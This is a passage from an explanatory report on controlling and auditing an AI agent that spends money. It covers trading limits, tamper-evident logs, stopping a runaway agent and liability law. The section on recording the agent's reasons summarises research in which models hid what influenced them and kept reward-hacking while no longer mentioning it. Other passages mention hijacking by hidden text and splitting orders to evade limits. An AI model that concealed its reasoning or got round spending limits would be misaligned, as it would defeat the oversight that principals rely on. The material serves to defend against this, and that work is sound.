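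The European Union's rules are more detailed. RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's main financial markets law, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it and again after any substantial change, and then introduce it with preset limits. They need price bands, maximum order sizes and limits on the number of messages they send. Their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. They also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders, though it doesn't have to sell what the algorithm has already bought.

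These rules mainly protect brokers and markets. A capital threshold stops customers from running up debts that the broker might have to cover, and a check on price or size stops errors from disturbing everyone else's trading. An agent can lose $500 through ordinary orders in well-known shares without breaking any of these rules. The duties under RTS 6 also fall on investment firms, and a customer with an agent usually isn't one.

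Since 2018, European regulators have protected retail customers by limiting how much they can borrow through contracts for difference, a popular kind of leveraged bet on prices, and by requiring brokers to make sure that customers can't lose more than their accounts hold. Robinhood's separate account and approval setting also protect customers, but they depend on the customer choosing sensible settings.

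The practice of retesting after a change is worth copying, because updating the model behind an agent in effect changes the trading algorithm. The forecasting firm should fix the model version where it can and repeat at least part of its trial whenever the version changes.

### Regulators on AI agents

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has so far applied its existing rules to AI agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive vice president at FINRA, describes what it learned from brokers that were beginning to use agents, including agents that devise strategies and carry out trades. Ruppert also lists the risks that FINRA set out in its 2026 oversight report. An agent may act without a person's approval or exceed what the user intended, its reasoning may be hard to reconstruct, and a badly designed reward may lead it to harm investors. The post creates no new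 requirements, and Ruppert writes that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a broker uses.

Oversight has a gap when customers bring their own agents. FINRA can ask how a broker supervises its own systems, but Robinhood states that it doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit customers' outside agents. According to Finder, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked SEC chair Paul Atkins in a June 2026 letter how the agency oversees this kind of trading, and requested an answer by July 31. A year earlier, the SEC had withdrawn a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers use predictive technology to guide investors. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said in 2024 that investment firms remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, but this also concerns firms' own tools more than agents that customers connect.

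For now, the forecasting firm should assume that no regulator requires anyone to check whether its agent trades sensibly.

### What trading contests show

The best-known contest between models is Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 first ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Six models each received $10,000 in real money to trade crypto perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price, never expire and allow heavy borrowing. The models all got the same instructions and price data but no news, and they traded without human help.

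| Model | Return after 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

It is tempting to conclude that Qwen was the best trader. But suppose none of the six had any skill, and each account rose or fell by about 6% on a typical day, which is plausible with borrowed money in crypto. Over 17 days, the standard deviation of each return, a measure of how widely the results spread, would be about 6% × √17 ≈ 25%. The luckiest of six independent accounts would finish about 1.27 standard deviations up on average, for a gain of 31%. Qwen's 22% is below that. (The six accounts weren't really independent, since they traded the same coins, but allowing for this wouldn't turn 17 days into good evidence of skill.)

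Nof1's next contest, which ended that December, moved to US stocks, and an unreleased version of Grok won. All of these models are now a year or more old, and current ones may well trade better. A short contest would still be a poor way to find out. If an agent beats the market by a% a year on average, and its yearly results vary around that average with a standard deviation of s%, then its lead is twice as large as the uncertainty only after about

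(2s / a)² years.

An agent whose true average advantage over the market is 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 15%, would need 36 years of results to show that the advantage isn't luck. With an average advantage of 10%, it would need nine years.

Four of the six accounts in Alpha Arena lost over 30% in less than three weeks. These losses are more informative than the win, and they are a good reason not to let an agent borrow, whichever model it runs on.

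Testing a strategy on past prices, which Robinhood suggests as a use for agents, provides more data, but a language model's training data includes reports of what happened later. Its "prediction" that a company will do well may simply repeat those reports. Researchers can also make a strategy look better by testing it on a few famous shares. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested published language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares, and found that much of their reported advantage disappeared.

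Because the forecasting firm's agent produces probabilities, the firm can test it by comparing each forecast with the outcome. If the agent makes 200 forecasts a month, the firm will learn far more this way than from a few trades. It shouldn't expect much income from the account. Beating the market by 5% on $500 earns an extra $25 a year, enough to pay for five of the $5 reviews.

### Limits for the $500 account

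The firm first has to decide whether a budget of $500 a month means a new deposit every month. If it adds $500 every month regardless of results, the agent could lose $6,000 in a year, or build up a $6,000 account under rules meant for a small one. It is safer to treat the $500 as a single deposit and add money only after a review. The firm should also hold a review if the account falls below $400.

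The agent can use only settled cash to buy from a list of about 30 heavily traded shares and ordinary funds. Neither a single order nor the total holding in any one company or fund can exceed $100. Some brokers accept only market orders for fractions of a share, so the list should favour shares that cost less than $100. Gross exposure stays at or below $400, which leaves some cash.

Event contracts would suit this agent better than shares in one way. For example, a contract might cost 40 cents and pay $1 if a central bank raises interest rates. The agent could lose only the 40 cents, and the payoff would depend on exactly what it forecasts. The firm could add event contracts later through a broker that lets agents trade them, once a person has read how each contract defines its outcome.

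Every order must name a price within 1% of the latest market price. The agent may make two purchases a day and ten a month. If it buys ten times and sells everything it buys, it makes twenty $100 trades a month, which cost about $1 in total at 0.05% each. The monthly limit doesn't count sales, so it never prevents the agent from reducing its risk. A separate limit of 20 order messages a day, including cancellations, stops runaway loops.

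The daily loss limit is $25. If the holdings typically move by 2% a day, a $400 portfolio gains or loses about $8, so ordinary days will rarely trigger the limit. Once losses reach $25, the agent can't buy anything until the next day. A person decides whether to sell everything, because selling automatically could lock in a bad price. On a very bad morning, one holding might open 40% lower and the other three 5% lower, and the firm would lose $55, more than twice the limit.

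With these limits, an attacker who takes over the agent can make it overpay by at most about $1 per purchase, or $10 a month, and sell for too little by a similar amount. The attacker could also make it buy poor shares from the list, but it's harder to profit from that than from selling the agent worthless shares.

Robinhood enforces only some of this, so the firm needs a proxy, a small program that sits between the agent and the broker and holds the only login. Robinhood's agent tools provide live prices, the account's value, past orders and a preview of each order with warnings, which is most of what the proxy needs. The proxy should count unfilled orders towards the exposure limit, just as the firm's ledger counts reserved money. It can also keep information about the owner's other accounts from reaching the model.

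During the trial, a person should approve every trade. After that, a $100 order in a cash account is too small to justify a review, which is worth its cost only for orders of $500 or more.

| Limit | Setting | Control that exists | What the firm has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | One deposit of $500 | Robinhood's separate agent account | A review before any top-up, or below $400 |
| Cash only | Settled cash, no short selling | A cash account, and long-only share orders at Robinhood | A check that borrowing is off |
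| Permitted instruments | About 30 shares and funds | Robinhood's block on futures and on options orders with several parts | Its own list, in the proxy |
| Order size | $100 | The trade limit for Robinhood's in-app agents | The same check for an outside agent |
| Price band | Within 1% of the latest price | Limit orders, which set the worst acceptable price | The comparison with the latest price |
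| Gross exposure | $400 in total, $100 per holding | The broker's check that the account can pay | Both totals, including unfilled orders |
| Daily loss | $25 | Robinhood's notifications and manual disconnection | An automatic block on purchases |
| Order rate | Two purchases a day, ten a month, 20 messages a day | The broker's checks for duplicate orders under Rule 15c3-5 | All three counts |

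## Keeping a record that others can verify

The forecasting firm now has a ledger for its budget, a launcher for its machines and a proxy for its trades, and each keeps a log. Those logs are enough for the firm's own monthly review. But suppose a client has agreed to reimburse the firm for data it buys for the client's project. The client can't access the firm's systems, and the firm could have edited the logs before handing them over.

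On March 11, 2027, the agent asks to buy a $60 file of the previous year's shipping records from Harbor Data. The firm's code refuses because the agent may spend only $15 at a time. Half an hour later, an employee approves the offer, the payment goes through and the file arrives. In June, the client's accountant finds the $60 on an invoice, remembers the $15 limit and asks who allowed the purchase.

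### What the record has to contain

The accountant needs enough information to repeat each check as it stood on March 11.

| Item | Entry for this purchase | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The firm, and the employee who approved | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent and model version | The agent's identifier and the exact model it ran on | Whether this is the agent the firm tested |
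| Limits in force | $15 per purchase, $300 a month, the approved sellers | Whether the purchase needed approval |
| Running total | $130 before, $190 after | Whether there was money left |
| Price and payee | $60 to Harbor Data, with the signed offer | What the firm agreed to buy |
| Payment | The processor's receipt | Whether the firm paid, and only once |
| Delivery | The file's hash, size and time of arrival | What the firm received |
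| Refusals | The agent's first request, and the rule that blocked it | Whether the limits worked |

The limits need a version number or date because they change. If the firm raises the limit to $75 in April, an entry marked only "within limits" doesn't show which limit applied in March. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, therefore stores the exact version of every mandate that applied and the result of each test. Blackburn and colleagues also give each set of rules a version, so a later reviewer can tell which set produced a decision.

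Refused requests are easy to leave out of the log because no money moved, but without them the log looks the same whether the agent never tried to exceed its limits or tried 400 times.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol lets an agent record delivery at the end of a task by adding a block with the hash of the result, its cost and whether anyone verified it. The block is optional and the agent writes it, so the firm should have its own software record what arrived.

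### Making changes visible

The firm can't alter Harbor Data's receipt without invalidating the seller's signature. Other entries, such as the refusal and the running total, have no outside signature. A hash chain can protect these from later changes. The hash of each entry covers the previous entry's hash as well as the entry's own text:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If the firm later changes $60 to $40 in one entry, that entry's hash no longer matches, and the chain breaks there. The idea is older than AI agents: *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that approves or refuses agents' actions, each row of the log also has a sequence number. A program recomputes the chain and reports whether the first break is a missing row or an altered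 one.

However, the firm holds the whole chain, so it can change an entry and recompute every later hash to make the chain consistent again. To expose this, someone needs a checkpoint, which is a hash copied from the original chain and stored where the firm can't change it. The firm could email the latest hash to the client every night or have a timestamping service sign it. It could then secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that a checkpoint on the operator's own systems isn't enough, because outsiders would still have to trust the operator.

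### A Merkle proof worked by hand

With a plain chain, the client can't check one entry against the nightly hash without seeing every later entry from that day, including purchases for other clients. A Merkle tree avoids this. The firm hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains, called the root, which becomes the checkpoint.

Suppose the log for March 11 has four entries, and the firm uses a toy hash that is easy to work out on paper. To combine x and y, it calculates 3x + 7y and keeps the last two digits. (Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results have up to 78 digits.)

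| Entry | Hash |
|---|---|
| 1. The firm's code refuses the $60 request | 17 |
| 2. An employee approves the offer | 42 |
| 3. The firm pays $60 | 08 |
| 4. The file arrives | 63 |

- Entries 1 and 2: 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which gives 45.
- Entries 3 and 4: 3 × 8 + 7 × 63 = 465, which gives 65.
- Root: 3 × 45 + 7 × 65 = 590, which gives 90.

The firm sends the client the number 90 that night. In June, it shows the client the employee's approval and the numbers 17 and 65. The client hashes the approval and gets 42, combines 17 with 42 to get 45, and combines 45 with 65 to get 90, so the approval was in the log on March 11. If the firm had forged the approval in June and the forgery's hash was 43, the same steps would give 52 and then 11, not 90.

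The client has seen only one entry, and the proof stays short as the log grows because doubling the log adds only one hash. A log of 5,000 entries needs 13 hashes, or 416 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes.

### What an intact log can't show

None of this reveals a purchase that the firm never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues formally that leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor their checkpoints, so both still verify. It also cites a test with 28 omissions and fabrications planted in a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside the software flagged all 28. The test is small, but its result is unsurprising because a hash chain protects only what someone has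 already recorded.

It is much easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than to prove that it never did. One signed receipt from a forbidden seller can prove a violation. To show that there were none, the firm needs independent records in which any violation would have appeared, such as the bank's statement for the agent's card. An accountant can match every charge on the statement to an entry in the log. This would expose an unlogged purchase on that card, but not one on a card the firm never mentioned.

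Not all designers of these systems acknowledge this limit. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only be true of entries that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which stores checkpoints of an agent's log on a blockchain, says explicitly that it doesn't aim for completeness.

A hash protects a false entry as well as a true one. If the agent reports that a file has 365 rows and nobody counts them, the log proves only that the agent reported it. Each entry should therefore name its source, such as the seller, the bank, the firm's software or the agent. A checkpoint proves that an entry existed by a certain time, but not that the event happened at the time recorded.

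Finally, the firm could keep two logs, one for the client and one for a tax auditor, and both would pass every test so far. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses consistency proofs to show that a later version of a log contains everything in an earlier version, in the same order. Each of the firm's logs could pass this check separately, although *Right to History* describes consistency proofs as a guarantee that a log hasn't split in two. Someone still has to compare the roots. If the client received a root of 90 for March 11 and the auditor received a root of 11, a phone call between them would expose the firm.

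An independent party, called a witness, can make this comparison routinely. It signs a new root only if the log extends the last version it signed, and it doesn't need to see the entries. If the client and the auditor accept only roots with signatures from at least two of the same three witnesses, the firm can't show them different logs unless at least one witness is dishonest.

### Records that other companies keep

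Because the firm can't prove that its own log is complete, an outsider has to rely heavily on records that the firm doesn't control.

| Record | Who produces it | Does it include refusals? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates and receipts | The parties to the purchase | Yes, if another company refused | Anyone who has the documents |
| CloudTrail | AWS | Yes, commands that AWS rejected | Anyone the customer lets in |
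| Broker's order records | The broker | Yes, orders that were never filled | Regulators |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Exchanges and brokers | Not all of them | Regulators |
| Public blockchain | The network that runs it | No, if the payment never reached it | Anyone |

AP2's receipts cover refusals too, but the refusal on March 11 produced no receipt because the firm's own code blocked the request before anyone else saw it. In a dispute, the credential provider, card network or payment processor may be able to supply the payment documents, but only the agent and the seller are likely to have those describing the purchase. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how to request them, so the firm should save its own copies immediately. The firm also has to log the running total and the model version, since AP2's closed payment mandate has no field for either.

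For compute, the firm can use CloudTrail, AWS's log of the commands given in a customer's account. If the firm turns on validation, AWS produces a signed digest every hour that lists the hour's log files and their hashes and includes the previous digest's signature (AWS, *CloudTrail digest file structure*). An hour without activity gets an empty digest, so an auditor can distinguish it from an hour whose records are missing. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, changing the log files after delivery without detection is computationally infeasible. The client therefore has to trust AWS, rather than the firm, to keep the log intact.

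If someone turns CloudTrail's validation off on January 2 and on again on January 10, no digest will ever cover the log files delivered in between. The firm should make sure its agent can't change this setting. Also, AWS's checking tool works only on files in their original storage location, so the accountant needs either access to that storage or a custom tool for checking copies.

The broker keeps the record of trades. SEC Rule 17a-3, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, which the US government publishes online in the eCFR, covers every order, "whether executed or unexecuted". The broker must record the order's terms, when it received and entered the order, and any change or cancellation. If a customer enters the order electronically, the broker must note that, but the rule doesn't require the broker to note whether a person or a program entered it. An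 order from a firm's AI agent may therefore look the same in the record as one from the firm's owner.

Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep their daily record of trades for at least six years. Order details, and documents authorizing someone to trade for an account, must be kept for at least three years. Electronic records once had to be in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC now also allows a system that logs every change, with its time and author, so that the broker can recreate the original. The rule doesn't require hash chains or outside witnesses, so it depends much more on inspections and penalties.

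A broker could still omit an order. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) makes such omissions easier to detect, because regulators can compare reports from brokers and exchanges across the US market. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, and the exchanges and FINRA declared it fully implemented in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), it recorded 154 trillion events in 2024. The CAT's initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, more than four times the 2016 estimate of $55.8 million. At 2024 volumes, that is about $1.60 per million events, so the cost comes mainly from the number of events.

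To cut the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail, the SEC now lets operators delete data older than three years and lets exchanges stop reporting messages they reject, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). On November 20, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the system, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the proposal would limit use of the data to authorized regulatory staff. The forecasting firm therefore couldn't use it to settle a dispute with its broker.

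Anyone can read a public blockchain, so the client could look up every stablecoin payment from the firm's known address, including any the firm left out of its log. The client wouldn't see what the firm bought or whether it arrived, and wouldn't find payments from an address the firm had kept secret. Competitors could also see that the firm pays Freight Index 1,800 times a month. It makes sense to keep sensitive details off the blockchain and publish only checkpoints there, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes.

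### Should the record include the agent's reasons?

Before approving the $60 purchase, the employee read the agent's explanation that the client's port forecast needed daily figures for 2026. An explanation like this is useful evidence only if it describes what actually led the agent to choose the file.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models test questions with hints about the answers and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A planted web page could similarly steer the forecasting agent to a seller without appearing in the agent's explanation.

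Written reasoning can still expose misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitoring model caught far more cheating by another model on programming tasks when it could read that model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalized the model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models were much worse at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning than what they wrote in their final answers. The reasoning an agent writes as it works is therefore probably better evidence than an explanation it writes for the log. All these tests used models older than today's best, which may be better at hiding their motives.

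The firm should keep the agent's reasons but label them as the agent's own statements, and no approval check should depend on them. If the agent writes that it is splitting an order to avoid the $15 limit, that is strong evidence of a problem, but a sensible reason is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The firm can learn more from facts it can check, such as which offers the agent compared, which pages it had read, and whether a forecast later used the file.

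### Reconstructing the $60 purchase

The accountant can now check the purchase from March 11. AP2 requires several of these comparisons when someone uses its documents as evidence in a dispute.

| Question | What the accountant compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employee approve this offer? | The employee's signature, and the offer's hash with the one in the mandate | Yes |
| Did the approval exist on March 11? | The Merkle proof with the root the client received that night | Yes |
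| Was there money left? | The ledger's total of $130 with the month's earlier payments | Yes, $170 |
| Was the payment for this offer? | The offer's hash in both mandates, and each receipt with its mandate | Yes |
| Did the firm pay only once? | The receipt with the card statement | Yes, one charge of $60 |
| Is this the file Harbor Data sent? | The file's hash with the one in the seller's signed delivery record | Yes |
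| Does the file match the offer? | 365 daily rows in the offer with 334 in the file | No, December is missing |

The employee's approval resolves the accountant's original question, because the $15 limit applied only to purchases the agent made alone. The comparison also shows that Harbor Data delivered an incomplete file. Who bears the loss depends on the seller's terms and how the firm paid.

The accountant could establish this only because the offer specified 365 rows. If it had described the product as "shipping records, 2026", the two sides could have argued over whether 334 rows was enough. The signed delivery record is just as important, because without it the seller could claim that the firm had deleted December before logging the file, and the firm's own checkpoint couldn't disprove that. AP2 doesn't include a signed delivery record, so the firm would have to arrange one with Harbor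 Data.

### Privacy and the cost of storage

Storing the record is cheap. If the firm logs 5,000 entries a month at two kilobytes each, six years of entries take up 720 megabytes. At a typical US price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them all costs less than two cents a month. A full copy of everything the agent's models read and write takes more space: 1.2 gigabytes for each month of use, at the compute budget's limit of 9.6 million tokens a day and about four bytes per token. Storing a full year of that text would cost about 33 cents a month.

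Privacy is a better reason to delete parts of the record. The log shows what the firm is trying to forecast and which employees approved purchases, and the pages the agent read may contain personal information. Encryption and Merkle proofs let the firm show an outsider one entry at a time, but nobody can check a monthly total from a single entry. To confirm that the agent stayed within $300, the client would have to see the amount of every purchase, including those for other clients. The firm could let an independent accountant see the whole log and confirm the total to the client.

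Deleting old entries would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the details of each action separately and including only their hash in the chain. After the retention period, the system erases the encrypted details, and the chain still verifies. An outsider can then confirm that the firm approved something on March 11, but not what it was. Short details, such as an employee's name, could be guessed and checked against the hash, so they need to be hashed with a random value, as in AP2's mandates. The firm has to delete that value along with the details.

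A reasonable policy would be to keep purchase entries for six years, as brokers do with trade records, and the pages and model output for six months, or longer if someone disputes a purchase. Data licences may require earlier deletion. If Harbor Data's licence had required the firm to delete the file after 30 days, the accountant would have had no rows to count in June. The firm should therefore log the row count when its software checks the file on delivery, and ask the seller to include the same count in its signed delivery record.

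## Stopping the agent, recovering money and assigning losses

The accountant who found December missing from the Harbor Data file could take a week to deal with it because the purchase was finished and couldn't cost the firm any more. The firm has much less time when an agent is still spending. Suppose an employee finds one Monday morning in May that the agent has bought five $15 files nobody needs, and has ten machines running and two share orders waiting in the brokerage account.

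### Six steps in order

1. **Stop new authority.** The employee freezes the data card, sets the wallet's caps to zero and cuts the agent off from its signing key, the launcher and the trading proxy. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because it may be following someone else's instructions.
2. **Cancel what is pending.** This includes unfilled share orders, queued computing jobs and card payments that sellers haven't collected yet.
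3. **End what keeps charging.** Machines, disks and subscriptions cost money whether or not the agent is active.
4. **Close or hedge open positions.** A hedge is a second position that gains value when the first one loses it.
5. **Preserve the record.** The employee saves the logs, mandates, receipts and web pages the agent read, and sends a hash of them to someone outside the firm.
6. **Claim refunds.** Deadlines differ between payment methods, and some begin with the first statement that shows the charge.

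This order deals with the fastest losses first. If ten machines cost $7.20 an hour in total, spending half an hour on receipts before stopping them costs $3.60, but at the DN42 agent's rate it would cost $136. The employee should still do one part of step 5 early, copying each machine's disk after stopping the machine and before deleting it, because deletion destroys the evidence.

Step 4 takes judgement. This agent can hold only heavily traded shares, so the firm doesn't have to sell them that morning even if buying them was a mistake. A short position would be urgent to close because its possible loss has no limit. Hedging mainly helps when the owner can't sell, such as when the exchange is closed but a related market is open. It is hardly worth the trouble for a $400 portfolio.

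### What continues after revocation

Revoking the agent's authority to spend works only once the revocation has reached every verifier. Many services accept a token after checking its signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A token revoked 40 minutes before it expires may therefore keep working for those 40 minutes. If the firm had revoked the January mandate on the 10th, a verifier that made only those two checks would have accepted purchases for three more weeks. Freezing the card works faster because the card issuer checks the card at each new payment.

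After revocation, the firm can still lose up to

r × t + F + C,

where r is the rate at which the agent can spend, t is the time until its last token stops working, F is the total of payments already in progress and C is the remaining cost of commitments. Say the agent's cloud token has 40 minutes left and allows $7.20 an hour, two $15 card payments are in progress, and a $12 monthly subscription has 11 payments to go. The total is $4.80 + $30 + $132 = $166.80. Most of that comes from the subscription, which a faster revocation wouldn't affect.

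| What the agent left behind | After the firm revokes access | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment in progress | The seller can still collect | The seller cancels it |
| Signed stablecoin payment | The seller can still submit it | Expiry, or an empty wallet |
| Subscription | It renews | Notice to the seller, on the contract's terms |
| Running machine | It keeps running | Someone stops it and deletes its disks |
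| Machine reserved for a year | The firm owes the full term | The provider's agreement, or a resale if the provider allows one |
| Unfilled share order | It may still go through | A cancellation that arrives before the trade |
| Shares | They keep gaining or losing value | A sale |

Blocking a payment doesn't cancel the debt behind it. If the firm empties the wallet after a seller has delivered a file, it may still owe the price. Replacing a card may not stop a subscription's charges, because card networks can pass the new number to sellers that bill the card regularly. A reserved machine can be the most expensive of these commitments. At a discounted $0.45 an hour, a one-year reservation costs $3,942, more than three months of the compute budget.

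The firm also has to tell its bank that it has revoked the agent's authority. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the US law firm Goodwin, someone who gives an agent their credentials is responsible for what follows unless they had already notified the bank of the revocation or the bank broke its own security procedures. Switching the agent off in its own app doesn't notify the bank, so the employee should write to the bank at step 1 and note the time.

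### Recovering money from each kind of payment

| Payment | Who decides on a refund | Best ground for a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Card issuer, under network rules | The file never arrived or doesn't match the offer | The seller can contest the claim |
| Bank transfer | The recipient, or a bank that broke the rules | The bank ignored a written limit | The recipient may have moved the money |
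| Stablecoin | The recipient | The seller's own refund policy | Nobody can reverse the payment |
| Cloud bill | The provider | An honest mistake, reported quickly | The provider usually owes nothing |
| Executed trade | The exchange | A price that was obviously wrong | An ordinary bad trade doesn't qualify |

Paying by card offers the best chance of recovering money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the card issuer generally refunds the cardholder first. The issuer can then pass the loss to the seller's bank, which can pass it to the seller, through a chargeback. The seller can contest the chargeback by showing that the customer properly authorized the payment, which is harder when an agent made it.

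Cloud credits depend on the provider's goodwill. AWS waived 71% of the DN42 bill, but that doesn't entitle other customers to a credit. The firm's own price band rules out most claims to have trades cancelled, because an exchange is very unlikely to cancel a trade within 1% of the market price.

The less of a payment the firm can recover, the lower the price at which it should require a person's approval. This threshold should therefore be much lower for stablecoin payments than for card payments.

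### Whether the agent's contract binds the firm

Under US law, a firm can't escape a contract just because software agreed to it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. E-SIGN, a federal law from 2000, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

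UETA lets a person undo some mistakes they make while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. That doesn't help a firm whose own agent makes the mistake. The firm would have to rely on ordinary contract law, which rarely releases one side from its own mistake unless the other side caused it or had reason to know about it.

Courts could also borrow from the law on human agents. An agent has actual authority to do what its principal told it to do and whatever that task implies. It has apparent authority if the principal's conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe that the agent may act. An employee who ignores a $15 limit that the seller doesn't know about can therefore still bind the employer to a $60 purchase. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous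 AI systems.

### When a payment is unauthorized

Whether the bank must refund the payment is a separate question from whether the contract is valid. In the US, the bank's duty to refund depends on the kind of account.

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Goodwin explains that if a consumer gives an agent their credentials, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorized, even if it goes beyond what the consumer intended. Regulation Z covers credit cards and treats a payment as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. It also lets consumers dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a consumer who notifies the bank properly is typically liable for at most $50 in unauthorized credit card payments and $500 in unauthorized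 debit card payments.

The forecasting firm gets less protection because it isn't a consumer, so Regulation E doesn't cover its bank account. Regulation Z's $50 limit on unauthorized use applies to a small firm's credit card, but the right to dispute undelivered goods doesn't, so the firm would depend on the card network's rules for those disputes. For commercial bank transfers, state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code let the bank and customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

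Article 4A also requires the bank to have followed any written instruction from the customer that restricts which payments it may accept. The firm should therefore give its bank the $15 and $300 limits in writing and get the bank to agree to them. If the limits exist only in the agent's settings, the firm can't argue that the bank failed to follow its instructions.

Goodwin considers the law on disputes between customers and their banks largely settled. But in September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, called the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). These views are compatible because the banks were describing liability among all the parties, including AI companies and sellers. Goodwin agrees that the law doesn't resolve disputes between a user and the company that provides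 the agent.

Even between customer and bank, two arguments remain open. First, Regulation E's presumption concerns a customer who hands over access to an account, and a mandate limited to $15 arguably never gave the agent access for a $300 payment. Second, the official commentary on Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorized if a thief obtained the customer's card or password through fraud, and a customer could argue that an attacker who takes over an agent with hidden text has done much the same. The bank would reply that the customer chose to trust the agent.

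US regulators haven't answered these questions. Federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance throughout 2026, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. A Treasury nominee declined to take a position when a senator asked her who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, FedScoop reports in *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. New York's banking regulator opened an inquiry into AI agents on December 3 and may propose safeguards, according to Hill (2026) in *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance*.

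### European payment law in late 2026

The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that the EU has no separate rules for payments by agents, so existing rules on consent, authentication and liability apply. Under the current directive, PSD2, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Business customers can agree to give up some of these protections, so the forecasting firm would need to check its contract.

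A new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. Parliament plans to vote on December 14, but the main refund rules would probably start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*. These rules add a full refund for consumers when a fraudster impersonates their own bank or payment company. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes this as a right for consumers whom the fraudster manipulated into paying. It would be hard to apply to an agent that paid because of hidden text on a data seller's page, since the attacker did not impersonate a bank or manipulate a person.

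The UK has a broader refund scheme for people tricked into making bank transfers. Since October 2024 it has covered consumers, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half (Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*). *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, applies the scheme to a small business whose agent pays invoices under £1,000. A fraudster hides new bank details in an invoice, and the agent sends the money to that account. The bank can argue that the owner authorized the payment by giving the agent a standing permission, so the rules on unauthorized payments don't apply. The refund scheme might not cover the loss either, because it defines a scam as one that deceives "a consumer", and the fraudster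 deceived only software.

RUSI distinguishes permission to pay known suppliers at verified bank details from broader permission to choose whom to pay. That distinction would favour the forecasting firm, because its list of five sellers shows what it agreed to. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the UK government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for such payments.

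### The UN's Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's guide (2025) explains that the law treats automated systems as tools without a will of their own. Article 7 attributes a system's action to whomever the parties agreed on or, if they made no agreement, to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not by itself change this attribution.

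Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens the rule. The seller can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the buyer could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it.

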